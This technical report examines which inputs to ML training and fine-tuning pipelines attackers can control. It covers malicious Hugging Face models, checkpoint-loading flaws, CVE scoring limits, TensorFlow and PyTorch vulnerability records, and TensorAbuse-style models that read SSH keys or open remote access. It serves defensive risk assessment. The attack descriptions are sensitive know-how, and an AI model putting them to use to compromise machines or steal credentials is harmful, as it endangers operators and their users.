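# Which inputs to training and fine-tuning pipelines an attacker can control

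## What a training pipeline takes in and who controls it

A training pipeline is the chain of programs that turns data into a machine-learning model. Many practitioners fine-tune an existing model instead of training one from scratch. They download a model that somebody else has trained and, as Hugging Face's *Fine-tuning* describes, continue the training on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Hugging Face is the company that runs the Hub, a website where people publish models and datasets for others to reuse. The computation runs on a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, a library that programmers use from Python and that does most of its arithmetic in C++ or on graphics processors (GPUs).

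Every stage of a training or fine-tuning job reads files or messages, many of them written by outsiders. An input is attacker-controlled when someone the operator does not trust can write its bytes and those bytes reach the operator's software. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) cites researchers who monitored Hugging Face for three months and found 91 malicious models and several poisoned dataset scripts. PyTorch's *Security Policy* and TensorFlow's equivalent both equate running an untrusted model with running untrusted code, yet Hugging Face's Hub exists so that people can reuse each other's models.

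### Harm to the machine and harm to the model

*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2026) separates attacks on the host system from attacks on the model's predictions. In an attack on the host, the attacker's code runs inside the training process with that process's privileges. It can read files and steal credentials, and on shared infrastructure it may reach other customers' data. Poisoning, which targets the predictions, leaves the host intact. The software works as intended, but the trained model misbehaves because of the examples it learned from.

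Defences against harm to the model do little against harm to the machine, and vice versa. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a training platform that hashes the files a training run produces, keeps them in access-controlled storage and signs the record of how the model was made. Those measures expose later tampering, but the platform does not check the data for quality or malicious intent, so a malicious dataset in a valid format still passes. A filter for poisoned examples can inspect an image only after a decoder has opened the file, which is too late if the file attacks the decoder. The two harms overlap in one direction, because code running in the training process can also rewrite the weights. What follows covers harm to the machine.

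### One fine-tuning job from download to upload

In a typical job, taken from Hugging Face's tutorial, a script fine-tunes Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, on a public dataset of horoscopes and publishes the result. The user first logs in with an access token so that the script can upload the finished model. From then on, the process that downloads and parses other people's files also has a credential for writing to the user's account.

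The script next fetches the tokenizer, a set of vocabulary and rule files used to convert text into the numbered units, or tokens, that the model works on. After preparing the data, the script loads the checkpoint from the same repository. The checkpoint is a saved file or folder that holds the model's weights, usually with a configuration file that specifies the model's architecture and size. Hugging Face's Transformers library loads all of these files.

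A model repository may also contain Python code, which Transformers should run only if the user consents through the `trust_remote_code` setting. That check has failed in more than one way. *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), a notice from CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, reports that one loading function copied a repository's Python file into a local cache before asking for consent. The file stayed there even if the user declined, and a later load of a trusted model could pick it up. *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) describes a more direct flaw, disclosed by researchers at Pluto, that allowed a malicious model to run code with the setting switched off, potentially exposing cloud credentials.

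The weights can carry code too. Many checkpoints still use Python's pickle format, which runs code as part of deserialization, the process of rebuilding objects in memory from a file. Sharing only the weights makes loading less dangerous. But as Digregorio and colleagues point out, users must still trust whoever supplies the architecture, custom layers, preprocessing code and software dependencies.

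The pipeline loads the horoscopes right after the tokenizer, using Hugging Face's `datasets` library to download and decode them. Text in a format such as CSV or Parquet needs little more than a table parser. Dataset repositories could once include a loading script, so fetching the data ran its publisher's Python code. In *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, the maintainers explain that they had to disable the online preview for such datasets because people were abusing it. Version 4.0 of the library dropped support for these scripts. It also moved audio and video decoding to TorchCodec, which relies on the media library FFmpeg, so loading a dataset of recordings involves far more parsing software than loading a table of sentences. In July 2026, attackers used malicious datasets to get into Hugging Face's own systems.

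The tokenizer then converts each horoscope to tokens and truncates it to 512 tokens. A data collator groups the horoscopes into batches and pads every sequence to the length of the longest one in its batch. Next, the script loads the checkpoint and starts training. Its hyperparameters specify three passes over the data, two sequences at a time on each device, and one update to the weights after every eight batches. The script saves a checkpoint after each pass and reloads the best one at the end. The output folder is therefore also an input, and anyone who can write to it during the run can substitute a file.

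The tutorial runs on one machine. In a larger job, each worker also receives weight updates and synchronization signals from its peers. PyTorch's distributed package reads that traffic, and its developers built it for closed networks, without authorization or encryption. Each worker typically has credentials for shared storage and access to the cluster's network. When training ends, the tutorial's script uploads the weights, generation settings, tokenizer and model configuration to the Hub, where other people can use them as inputs to their own pipelines.

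Most of these stages do not need the credentials that the process holds. Downloading a public model or dataset does not require a write token, and decoding a file already on disk requires no account. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) observes that training typically requires only read access to the datasets. Only the upload needs the write token, but in the tutorial's single script the token is present throughout.

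Measurements by Digregorio and colleagues suggest that operators could tighten permissions, because ordinary models appear to behave regularly enough to need few in each phase of their life. The researchers divided that life into loading, inference (producing predictions) and training, listed the operating-system interactions each phase should produce, and treated any others as suspicious. They observed no false alarms and no missed attacks on the host across 77,974 models from the Hub, 31 demonstration attacks and 334 models from earlier research. However, they were evaluating their own system, and they plan to release the materials for reproducing the evaluation only after peer review.

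### Who can write each input

*SoK* (2026), a survey of colluding attackers in machine-learning pipelines, lists separate providers of models, code and data, as well as the trainer and the company that deploys the trained model. One organisation may fill several of these roles. When a laboratory trains its own model, its staff choose all the inputs, including some that other people wrote. A data-only service takes examples and settings from the customer and trains the model with the provider's code. A code-accepting service runs the customer's own program or container (a package that bundles a program with the software it depends on).

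The table shows who can write each input in the usual form of each arrangement. Some services differ, for instance by letting customers bring their own checkpoint to an otherwise data-only service. Pre-tokenized shards are files of token IDs prepared before the job starts.

| Input | Laboratory's own run | Data-only service | Code-accepting service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | Staff, and authors of public code they reuse | Provider | Customer |
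| Packages | Outside maintainers; staff choose | Outside maintainers; provider chooses | Outside maintainers or customer; customer chooses |
| Model configuration | Staff, or publisher of the base model | Provider, or publisher of the base model | Customer, or any publisher the customer picks |
| Weights | Publisher of the base model, or staff | Provider, or publisher of the base model | Customer, or any publisher the customer picks |
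| Tokenizer files | Publisher of the base model, or staff | Provider, or publisher of the base model | Customer, or any publisher the customer picks |
| Text | Authors of scraped pages, dataset publishers, staff | Customer, and the customer's own sources | Customer, and the customer's own sources |
| Images, audio, video | Authors of scraped files, dataset publishers, staff | Customer, where the service accepts media | Customer, and the customer's own sources |
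| Pre-tokenized shards | Staff, or a dataset publisher | Provider | Customer, or a dataset publisher |
| Hyperparameters | Staff | Customer, within the provider's limits | Customer |
| Traffic from peer machines | Any machine that can reach the training network | Provider's machines, if the network is closed | Customer's workers, and other tenants if isolation fails |

In the laboratory's column, strangers appear mainly as publishers of files: weights, text, media and packages. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* limits such an attacker to creating and distributing a model file. The attacker cannot change the victim's environment, configuration settings or loading options, so a laboratory that chooses a restricted loading mode keeps it whatever the file contains.

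A customer of a service that accepts code has much more control, because they supply both the file and the program that loads it. They also set the loading options, so no option protects the provider. The provider must rely on a trust boundary around the whole job. A trust boundary is the line where a less trusted party's code or data meets more trusted software, credentials or data. On a data-only service, the boundary lies in the provider's own parsers, and how much the customer can control depends on how much of the computation the submitted examples can influence.

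### Four degrees of control

Control over values is the narrowest kind of control. A customer who submits sentences decides which token numbers appear in a tensor, the array of numbers a framework operates on, but the operator's code has already fixed which operations will run. Each operation runs as a kernel, a piece of native C++ or GPU code. An attacker's values therefore pass through the parser and the tokenizer and then reach only the kernels that the model uses. They matter where a kernel's behaviour depends on the values, as when it uses a token number to pick a row from a table and must first check that the row exists.

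An attacker who controls the shapes and sizes of inputs can influence the code that uses dimensions to decide how much memory to reserve, where each row begins, and how to handle an empty or enormous array. In the horoscope job, the longest example sets the width of its batch, though the cut at 512 tokens limits the effect. Raw media gives an attacker more control over sizes. An image file specifies its own width and height, and a decoder reserves memory based on them before it reads the pixels. If the specified size doesn't match the data and the decoder fails to notice, it can write past the end of the reserved memory.

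Anyone who controls the graph, the network of operations that makes up the model, chooses which kernels run. They can call on the rest of the framework, including operations that no ordinary model contains and combinations that the framework's developers may never have tested. Someone who controls the configuration can reach just as much code when a library finds and builds the components that a file names. Keras, a library for building models, had such a flaw, CVE-2025-1550. Digregorio and colleagues explain that an attacker could abuse the way Keras looked up and created the components named in a model file to run their own code as the file loaded, even in the mode that Keras offered as safe.

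An attacker who controls the code does not need a flaw in the framework. The customer's program can call any library in its environment, open files, make network connections and probe the operating system beneath it. The sandbox restricts the program by limiting which files and network addresses it can reach and which system calls it can make.

Each degree of control normally includes the narrower ones, since whoever writes the graph also sets its shapes and whoever writes the code sets everything. A vulnerability matters in practice to the extent that it gives a party more control than the operator meant to grant. The Keras flaw gave control over code to anyone who controlled the configuration. A kernel bug that sentences alone could trigger would give that control to a customer of a data-only service, which would be a serious breach. The same bug would add little for a customer who may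 already run any program in the same process.

### CVE records, severity scores and memory-safety bugs

Most public information about such flaws is published as CVE records. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, each vulnerability in its catalogue has one record, and partner organisations around the world assign and publish these records. Each record's number lets people confirm that they are discussing the same flaw.

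CVE-2026-24747 is a typical vulnerability record for a framework. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) reports that PyTorch's restricted loading mode, `weights_only`, did not properly validate a checkpoint's pickle instructions or its storage metadata, which describes the data in the file. A crafted checkpoint could corrupt memory and potentially run the attacker's code. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.10.0.

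This is a memory-safety bug, which NSA's *U.S. and International Partners Issue Recommendations to Secure Software Products* (2023) defines as a coding error that lets a program access, write, allocate or release memory in unintended ways. One example is a buffer overflow, in which the program writes past the end of a reserved area of memory. Another is a use after free, in which it keeps using memory it has already released. Often the program just crashes, but an attacker who can choose what data ends up in the wrong place may be able to take control of the program.

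Some languages prevent most such errors by checking bounds and managing memory automatically. SoS-VO's *NSA & CISA Urge Adoption of Memory‑Safe Languages to Prevent Critical Vulnerabilities* counts Python and Rust among them. *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, calls moving to these languages the most comprehensive mitigation available. A framework gets only part of the benefit, because its Python interface runs on top of native code. Debian's source package for PyTorch 2.6.0 contains about 1.28 million lines of Python and 900,000 of C++.

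Records often carry a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In the current versions, scores up to 3.9 are low, and medium starts at 4.0, high at 7.0 and critical at 9.0, according to *Vulnerability Metrics* from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The PyTorch flaw scored 8.8. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the factors behind that score. An attacker can deliver the file over a network, with low complexity and no prior privileges, but a user has to take some action. The possible damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability is high.

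Nothing in that list concerns the operator's own pipeline. FIRST, which owns the scoring system, stresses in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) that the base score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk, because it is independent of the environment in which the software runs. The base score of 8.8 is the same for a laboratory that loads only its own checkpoints as for a service that loads its customers' checkpoints. FIRST provides further metrics for threat and environment, but leaves the organisation using the software to fill them in.

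Even the base metrics can be a poor guide to who can mount an attack. Exploiting the Transformers flaw that wrote Python files to disk also begins with a stranger publishing a model repository. Yet OSV's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) lists it at 7.8, with a local attack vector and some privileges required, whereas the PyTorch flaw counts as a network attack that requires none. The affected versions are also uncertain. CERT/CC gives 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 and OSV gives 4.57.0 to 5.16.1, so an operator who checked only one could wrongly conclude that an installation was safe. CERT/CC reported no patch in its notice, but its data file for the flaw links to Hugging Face's release 5.17.0, which suggests that a fix followed.

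These records are also getting less independent checking. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, reports that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. Since April 15, 2026, it has prioritized records that meet its criteria and no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the submitter has supplied one. For many framework flaws, an operator will therefore have only the submitter's score and must work out alone whether an attacker can trigger the flaw in the software as deployed, using the inputs the attacker controls.

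## What 400 TensorFlow CVEs do and do not measure

TensorFlow has far more published vulnerabilities than PyTorch. *Google tensorflow Vulnerabilities*, a page from the tracker RadicalNotion.AI, lists 432 CVE records since 2019. The same tracker's *Linux Foundation pytorch Vulnerabilities* lists 31 since 2022. Most of the gap comes from how the two projects and outsiders decided which bugs deserved a record, so the counts don't show that TensorFlow is more than ten times as dangerous to run.

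### Counts by year

The yearly TensorFlow figures in the table come from stack.watch's *Google Tensorflow* page and add up to the same 432. The site lists PyTorch under two product names, so the last two columns come from its *Linux Foundation Pytorch* and *Pytorch* pages. The 2026 figures cover only the first months of the year.

| Year | TensorFlow records | Average score | PyTorch, as "Linux Foundation Pytorch" | PyTorch, as "Pytorch" |
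|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7 | 9.30 | – | – |
| 2020 | 35 | 6.59 | – | – |
| 2021 | 201 | 6.62 | – | – |
| 2022 | 164 | 7.17 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 22 | 7.78 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 1 | 7.50 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 | 2 | 7.00 | 9 | 16 |
| 2026 | 0 | – | 0 | 2 |

About 84% of TensorFlow's CVE records date from 2021 and 2022, and only three appeared after 2023. The one from 2024 has a 2023 CVE number and concerns a crash that TensorFlow fixed in version 2.13. Of the two from 2025, one affects TensorFlow Serving, a separate program for deploying models, and the other is a report that a compiled layer returned random results.

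PyTorch's CVE list grew as new TensorFlow CVEs became scarce. The two PyTorch product names seem to share records in 2022 and 2024 but not in 2025, when their counts add up to 25. Debian also tracks 25 PyTorch records with 2025 CVE numbers. An operator who looked up only one name would miss much of that year's list.

### Mostly crashes

GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Tensorflow package* lists 21 advisories for 2023. Seven are null-pointer errors, in which the program follows an empty address and the operating system stops it. Four are floating-point exceptions, typically a division by zero. One is a failed CHECK, a test in TensorFlow's code that aborts the process when an assumption is false. An attacker can normally use these twelve only to crash the process. Four others are more serious: two heap overflows, a write outside the reserved memory, and a double free, in which the program releases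 the same memory twice.

*IvySyn* (Christou, Jin and colleagues, 2022) generated 86 short Python programs that each crashed TensorFlow. Of these crashes, 56 were deliberate aborts and four were floating-point exceptions. The other 26 were segmentation faults, or illegal memory accesses, which the researchers examined with a memory-error detector. Eighteen were null-pointer errors. Only the remaining eight read or wrote memory in a way that an attacker might be able to steer, and the researchers did not build exploits to confirm that any of them could be used in an attack.

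According to the tracker RadicalNotion.AI, neither TensorFlow nor PyTorch has a record in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. The tracker lists public exploits for 260 of TensorFlow's records and 17 of PyTorch's. Many TensorFlow advisories include a few lines of Python that reproduce the crash, and these snippets are probably the only public exploits for a good share of the 260. CISA had recorded no exploitation of CVE-2026-24747, the PyTorch checkpoint flaw, as of January 30, 2026.

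An empty catalogue is weak evidence of safety, since a company may never report an attack inside its own training cluster. But it is consistent with the attacks seen in public. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three platforms between March 25 and May 5, 2026, and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. One opened a remote shell on the victim's machine and had been downloaded 108 times when they detected it. An attacker who can get a victim to load such a file has little reason to look for a bug in a TensorFlow kernel.

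### Why a model author's bug can score as a remote attack

CVE-2022-41900 is a memory error in fractional pooling, an operation that shrinks an array by a given ratio. An illegal ratio triggers the error. The ratio is part of the layer's definition, so in an ordinary model the developer sets it before any data arrives. stack.watch nevertheless lists the flaw as critical, with a score of 9.8. In CVSS 3.1, that score means a remote attacker with no account could easily exploit the flaw, without any action by a user, and do serious damage.

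The score is possible because CVSS has no metric for the attacker's role in building a model. "Attack vector" describes how the malicious input travels, and a model can travel over a network. "Privileges required" refers to access rights on the target system, and a stranger who publishes a model has none. Someone scoring a flaw in a library also cannot know which programs will call it, and FIRST advises assuming the reasonable worst case. Christou and colleagues chose such a case as their typical victim, IBM's Watson Discovery, an online service that uses TensorFlow internally and receives requests from its users.

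The formula gives little weight to whether a victim must first load the attacker's file. In version 3.1, the base score for an ordinary flaw is the sum of an exploitability term and an impact term, rounded up to one decimal. For an easy network attack that needs neither privileges nor user action, exploitability is

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.9.

A crash that harms only availability adds 3.6, for a total of 7.5, the score of most of TensorFlow's crash records from 2023. If a user has to take some action, the last factor falls to 0.62 and the total to 6.5. Where the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability is high, the same change lowers the score from 9.8 to 8.8. Requiring user action therefore lowers the score by about one point, even though this condition determines whether many operators are exposed at all.

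Scorers apply that condition inconsistently. CVE-2026-24747 loses that point because a user has to load the checkpoint. An earlier flaw in the same restricted loading mode also has no effect until somebody loads the file, but OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) gives it 9.3 under version 4 of CVSS, with no user interaction required. The scores differ more for a flaw in PyTorch's loader for `.pt2` files, a format for exported models. OSV's *CVE-2026-4538* (2026) rates it 1.9 (low), and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-139* (2026) rates it 7.8 (high). The two entries use different versions of the scoring system, but the lower score is also based on slight damage and the higher one on severe damage.

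RadicalNotion.AI gives TensorFlow's records a mean score of 6.0, whereas stack.watch's yearly figures work out to a mean of about 6.9 for the same number of records. The trackers probably use different scores when a record has several.

### How fuzzing filled TensorFlow's list

A fuzzer is a program that calls other software with many malformed inputs and watches for crashes. Machine learning frameworks are well suited to fuzzing because they offer thousands of functions that accept arrays of any size. IvySyn, the fuzzer that Christou and colleagues built, first tests native kernels, the low-level code beneath a framework's Python functions. It feeds a kernel arrays with random dimensions, extreme values or no elements. When the kernel crashes, IvySyn finds a public Python function that passes the same input to it, then writes a short program that demonstrates the bug.

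IvySyn tested 1,159 kernels in TensorFlow and PyTorch and found crashes in 184. It produced demonstration programs for 135 of them, and the developers fixed 61 vulnerabilities and assigned 39 CVE numbers, 22 of them for deliberate aborts. Each demonstration proves that a programmer can crash the framework by calling a function directly. The researchers acknowledge that whether someone who only supplies data can do the same depends on how a given model uses its inputs.

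TensorFlow's security policy at the time counted almost every such crash as a vulnerability, because it covered any bug that made TensorFlow access memory it did not own or terminate uncleanly. The project published numbered advisories for these bugs and credits many of those from 2023 to a team at the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 and to Google's own bug-bounty programme. *Security Knowledge-Guided Fuzzing of Deep Learning Libraries* (2023) used 376 earlier security records to derive rules for generating bad inputs. The resulting fuzzer found 135 flaws that its creators reported as vulnerabilities, and developers had confirmed 76 of them by publication.

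Researchers kept finding bugs in TensorFlow after the CVE count fell sharply. *Your Fix Is My Exploit* (2025) reports 27 bugs in the then-latest version, 16 of which already existed in version 2.10, which earlier fuzzers had tested. Most of the 27 came from missing argument checks, a cause that recurs in the CVE records from 2021 and 2022. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs* (2025) describes another bug, a crash in TensorFlow 2.19, and identifies it by the number of a public bug report.

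Bug reporters also met more resistance. In March 2023, TensorFlow was still publishing advisories for null-pointer errors. But two TensorFlow reports from the end of that month on the bug-bounty platform huntr, one for a null-pointer error and one for a floating-point exception, are marked "not applicable". Similar reports from February 2024 are marked "informative", and some from October 2024 are marked as spam.

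### Why PyTorch has so few records

PyTorch's short CVE list does not reflect fewer or milder bugs. The crashes IvySyn found in PyTorch included 33 segmentation faults. Christou and colleagues could analyse 29 of them, and 19 were potentially exploitable, compared with eight for TensorFlow. Yet PyTorch's only CVE record from 2022 concerns a parser that evaluated text as Python code, and the project has none from 2023. The 39 CVE numbers assigned to IvySyn's findings must therefore have gone almost entirely to TensorFlow, even though its crashes were less serious.

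PyTorch's bugs mostly remained ordinary bug reports. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Fuzzers* (2023) searched both projects' GitHub pages by keyword and collected 2,459 candidate issues for PyTorch and 334 for TensorFlow. The paper attributes the difference to PyTorch having more reported issues, and notes that TensorFlow also publishes weaknesses as security advisories. PyTorch had no comparable definition of a vulnerability to apply. The policy that shipped with version 1.13.1, *Reporting Security Issues*, is seven lines long and only explains where to send a report.

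The total for the field depends just as much on what researchers include. *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied 3,049 vulnerabilities from CVE records and from open-source tools such as TensorFlow, PyTorch, Keras, Caffe and OpenCV.

Outsiders produced much of the 2025 growth in PyTorch's CVE count. GCVE's *CVE-2025-3136* (2025) cites a public issue on PyTorch's GitHub page and entries in VulDB, a vulnerability database that can assign CVE numbers itself. The process can be quick. On March 7, 2026, ez-lbz sent VulDB a proposed code change that would make PyTorch load `.pt2` files more strictly (*pytorch PyTorch 2.10.0 Release deserialize*, 2026). VulDB's moderators processed the submission two weeks later, and CVE-2026-4538 appeared the next day with a note that PyTorch had not yet responded.

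The quality of CVE records varies. Two of the PyTorch records that stack.watch reproduces, CVE-2025-2953 and CVE-2025-3730, include a note that the flaw's existence is in doubt and cite PyTorch's own warning about unknown models. Debian's list includes records for a wrong numerical result and a Python name error. Another record lists the affected versions as "before 3.7.0", apparently a typo, where neighbouring records list 2.7.0.

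This noise wastes operators' time. In *1 High-Security vulnerability found in Black Duck scan*, a thread on PyTorch's developer forum, a user had upgraded the framework because a commercial scanner rated it a high risk, then got the same alarm again. A reply suggested that the alarm came from a CVE record that had since been rejected, probably because it concerned distributed features that PyTorch considers safe only in a trusted environment. But an operator who ignored the whole list would miss CVE-2025-32434, which allows a checkpoint to run code in the mode meant to prevent it. It is one of the 30 PyTorch entries, out of 31, for which Debian has issued no security advisory, and Debian's "bookworm" release remains vulnerable.

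### TensorFlow's policy, old and new

Both versions of TensorFlow's policy treat models as programs and recommend running untrusted ones in a sandbox. The older version warns that TensorFlow itself is not a sandbox. A graph can read and write files, use the network and start other processes with the permissions of the process that executes it.

The older version of TensorFlow's security policy distinguishes between what an operation is supposed to do and what it is not. A `FileWriter` that writes a file is working as specified, but if `MatMul`, which multiplies matrices, lets someone run binary code, that is a vulnerability no matter who built the graph. The current version accepts memory corruption in an operation as a security issue only if it is "reachable and exploitable through production-grade, benign models", so a `MatMul` bug that needs a malicious graph no longer qualifies. Reporters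 must demonstrate an exploit against one of the models Alphabet publishes on TensorFlow Hub, and explain who could carry out the attack and what that person would gain.

A stored copy from May 2024 already contains TensorFlow's new wording. The project's numbered advisories end in 2023, and nearly all of that year's records appeared in March. TensorFlow therefore probably changed the wording between March 2023 and May 2024, although it may have become stricter in practice earlier.

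The policy treats checkpoints separately because their danger depends on the graph that uses them. The older version gives the example of a graph in which a stored variable selects either a harmless branch or an unsafe one, so whoever supplies the checkpoint can choose the branch without changing the graph. In the current version's example, the model uses a text variable to build a file path, so a malicious checkpoint can redirect what the program reads or writes. A service that lets customers supply weights for a fixed architecture faces this risk. The older version advises such a service to audit its model carefully and run it in a sandbox.

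A less prominent clause covers eager mode, the TensorFlow 2 default, which runs operations one at a time. Eager mode skips the functions that work out array shapes in advance and the checks inside them. TensorFlow's developers consider the security impact low, reasoning that an attacker would have to control the model. But shapes can also come from data, as they do in the horoscope job.

TensorFlow's policy makes the operator of a shared system responsible for isolating tenants. TensorFlow's ModelServer can combine graphs from several saved models and run them in parallel. The policy assumes that any tenant who provides a model, graph or checkpoint can execute code within the service. The operator must therefore keep tenants away from each other's data and separate their network traffic, so that one tenant cannot send graphs to run under another's identity. A breach caused by missing isolation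 does not count as a TensorFlow vulnerability. Neither does an outage for all users caused by a model that exhausts a server's resources. Attacks on the GPU itself are for the hardware vendor to address.

### PyTorch's policy

The security policy that shipped with PyTorch 2.6.0 is much more detailed than its seven-line predecessor and starts from the same premise as TensorFlow's. PyTorch recommends distributing a model's weights separately from its Python code and running untrusted models in a container or virtual machine. It considers safetensors, which stores only arrays and simple metadata, the safest format for weights. It describes loading a checkpoint with `weights_only=True` as "secure to our knowledge", though with a larger attack surface than safetensors, and says users must never load an untrusted checkpoint with that setting off.

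Its unusually broad definition of an untrusted model includes models that use data from unknown sources, and it cites research on poisoning. Read literally, the definition covers most models that a fine-tuning service produces for its customers.

The section on untrusted inputs in PyTorch's policy offers little help to someone who runs such a service. It begins with sound general advice to limit the model's permissions and install security patches. The rest is largely about prompt injection, malicious text that changes a language model's behaviour. The suggested defences are testing models against such text, restricting the allowed characters and filtering out script fragments. The section does not discuss malformed tensors or the decoders that turn files into tensors, and the policy has no counterpart to TensorFlow's clauses on tenant isolation.

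PyTorch also declares that none of the topics in its advice on secure use count as vulnerabilities. In practice the project has been less strict, and it fixed CVE-2025-32434 and CVE-2026-24747, which both broke the restricted loading mode that the advice covers. Alexander Lent, commenting on the second flaw in Red Hat's bug tracker, argued that any hole in this mode is a real security issue because users expect it to be safe. TensorFlow's current policy is similar in that a bug counts as a vulnerability only if it affects a use that the developers describe as safe.

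### What a TensorFlow model can do without a bug

If models are programs, an attacker who controls one should be able to do harm without corrupting memory. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on TensorFlow 2.15.0 in *My model is malware to you*. They found 1,083 of what they call persistent APIs, functions whose operations remain part of a saved model, and used language models to help classify what each one could do. Among these functions, they identified five main capabilities, including file access and network messaging.

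The researchers used twenty of the functions to build four complete attacks, which they named TensorAbuse. Digregorio and colleagues later re-ran the published demonstrations and described each attack. The first writes a Python file that takes the place of a widely used library, so the attacker's code runs when a program next imports it. The second reads a private file, such as an SSH key, and sends it to a remote server. The third contacts a server to reveal the victim's IP address. The fourth adds the attacker's key to the list of those allowed to log in, which gives the attacker remote access to the machine. All four act when the model runs, so inspecting only the loading step would miss them.

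Hugging Face's checks, TensorFlow Hub and the scanner ModelScan detected none of the attacks. Ali and Case consider it impractical to block the operations outright because they are legitimate and ordinary models use some of them. Their tool runs a model, traces the requests it makes to the operating system and links each request to the operation that caused it. In their evaluation, it detected all 29 published evasion techniques they tried, including the abuse of TensorFlow's functions. However, it misses payloads that stay dormant during the test, and the operator still needs somewhere safe to run the file because the tool has to execute the model.

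TensorAbuse supports the policies' premise. The security company HiddenLayer had already extended its work on malicious PyTorch models to TensorFlow in *Machine Learning Models are Code* (2023). Someone who accepts complete models from strangers could fix every kernel bug in the 432 records, and an attacker could still read files and send them out.

### The dispute over the benign-model test

TensorFlow's current test requires an exploit against one of Alphabet's models, but a kernel that corrupts memory is just as broken without one. The test is also a poor measure of exposure elsewhere, because another company's benign model may use an operation that none of Alphabet's models contain. The change from the older policy has practical consequences too. Without a CVE record, vulnerability scanners don't flag the bug, and operators on older versions have no prompt to upgrade. TensorFlow used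 to prepare patch releases for every version up to a year old, but now generally batches fixes with a quarterly release.

Security bodies outside Google have used different criteria for what counts as a vulnerability. In June 2024, HiddenLayer reported that a Keras model with a layer from TensorFlow Probability, an add-on library, could run hidden Python code when a user loaded it. Google replied three days later that the risk did not meet its threshold for escalation. CERT/CC treats a closely related behaviour, code stored in the Lambda layers of older Keras models, as a code-injection vulnerability and an example of a common weakness in formats that package code with data. Newer versions of Keras refuse to load such layers by default, but only from files in the newest format, so a user who knows about the safeguard may wrongly assume that it covers an older file.

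The reply to the critics is that a sandbox is necessary anyway. An attacker who writes the graph can already use TensorFlow's intended file and network operations, so a memory bug in another kernel adds little. A sandbox that contains those operations should also contain most of the damage from the bug. This seems right for services that run strangers' models. A CVE for every crash would give them a long list of patches without reducing their main exposure.

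The reply is weaker where the operator has removed the powerful operations. The older policy mentions services that allow only a short list of safe operations, although it still recommends a sandbox for them. On such a service, a `MatMul` bug that runs binary code would defeat the restriction. The same is true of a data-only service, because its customers cannot add file or network operations to the graph. The TensorFlow project would still recognise a memory bug that training examples alone could exploit as a vulnerability, provided somebody could demonstrate it on one of Alphabet's models. The totals of 432 and 31 do not separate such bugs from bugs that require the attacker to supply the graph.

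## Whether training data alone can trigger a kernel bug

Training data alone can trigger a kernel bug when the faulty argument comes from the data. Most of the TensorFlow bugs traced below depend instead on a setting the developer chooses when writing the program. A typical CVE record describes a function call with a bad argument, but not who would supply that argument in a working pipeline. To find out, an operator has to trace the argument back from the kernel to a file, a configuration or a line of code.

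Whether training data alone can trigger a kernel bug depends partly on which of an operation's arguments the data can reach. *May the Feedback Be with You!* (2025), a paper on fuzzing machine-learning frameworks, uses PyTorch's two-dimensional convolution as an example. A fuzzer sets parameters such as the step between positions and the padding at the edges, then creates a four-dimensional array as the input. In an ordinary image model, the developer sets those parameters, and only the array contains image data. TensorFlow formally separates the two. An operation's attributes are fixed once the developer has built the graph, while its inputs are tensors that arrive when the graph runs. An attacker therefore needs control over the graph or the code to set a bad attribute, but may be able to supply a bad input through data alone, depending on what feeds that input.

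### Seven TensorFlow bugs

GitHub published an advisory for each of the seven bugs in the table, and TensorFlow has fixed them all. The bugs show that a bad argument can come from varied sources, but they were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate how common each source is among the 432 records.

| Bug | Faulty argument | Usual supplier | Effect | GitHub's score | Possible from a training example if the model is benign? |
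|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2022-23581 | Structure of the saved model | Author of the graph | Deliberate abort | 6.5 | No |
| CVE-2022-21732 | Number of threads | Author of the input pipeline | Memory exhaustion | 4.3 | No |
| CVE-2022-21733 | Padding width | Author of the text preprocessing | Memory exhaustion | 4.3 | No |
| CVE-2023-33976 | Number of dimensions | Author of the calling code | Segmentation fault | 7.5 | Only if the code passes on arrays of any rank unchecked |
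| CVE-2022-35939 | Positions to write to | Model code, sometimes from data | Write to the wrong place, or crash | 7.0 | Yes, if the model takes positions from data and runs in TensorFlow Lite |
| CVE-2022-23585 | PNG file | Whoever supplies the image | Memory leak | 4.3 | Yes |
| CVE-2021-41220 | Group size and keys | Distributed-training code | Use after free | 7.8 | No |

CVE-2022-23581 is a bug in Grappler, the part of TensorFlow that rewrites a graph into a faster equivalent before running it. According to OSV's *GHSA-fq86-3f29-px2c* (2022), an attacker who alters a SavedModel, TensorFlow's format for complete models, can make one of Grappler's internal checks fail and abort the process. A customer who submits only examples cannot alter the SavedModel.

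The thread-count bug, CVE-2022-21732, affects an operation that creates a pool of threads. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3158* (2026), TensorFlow rejected negative counts but set no upper limit, so a huge number used up the machine's memory. The count is an attribute, so a data-only service would expose it only if it let customers choose the number of threads.

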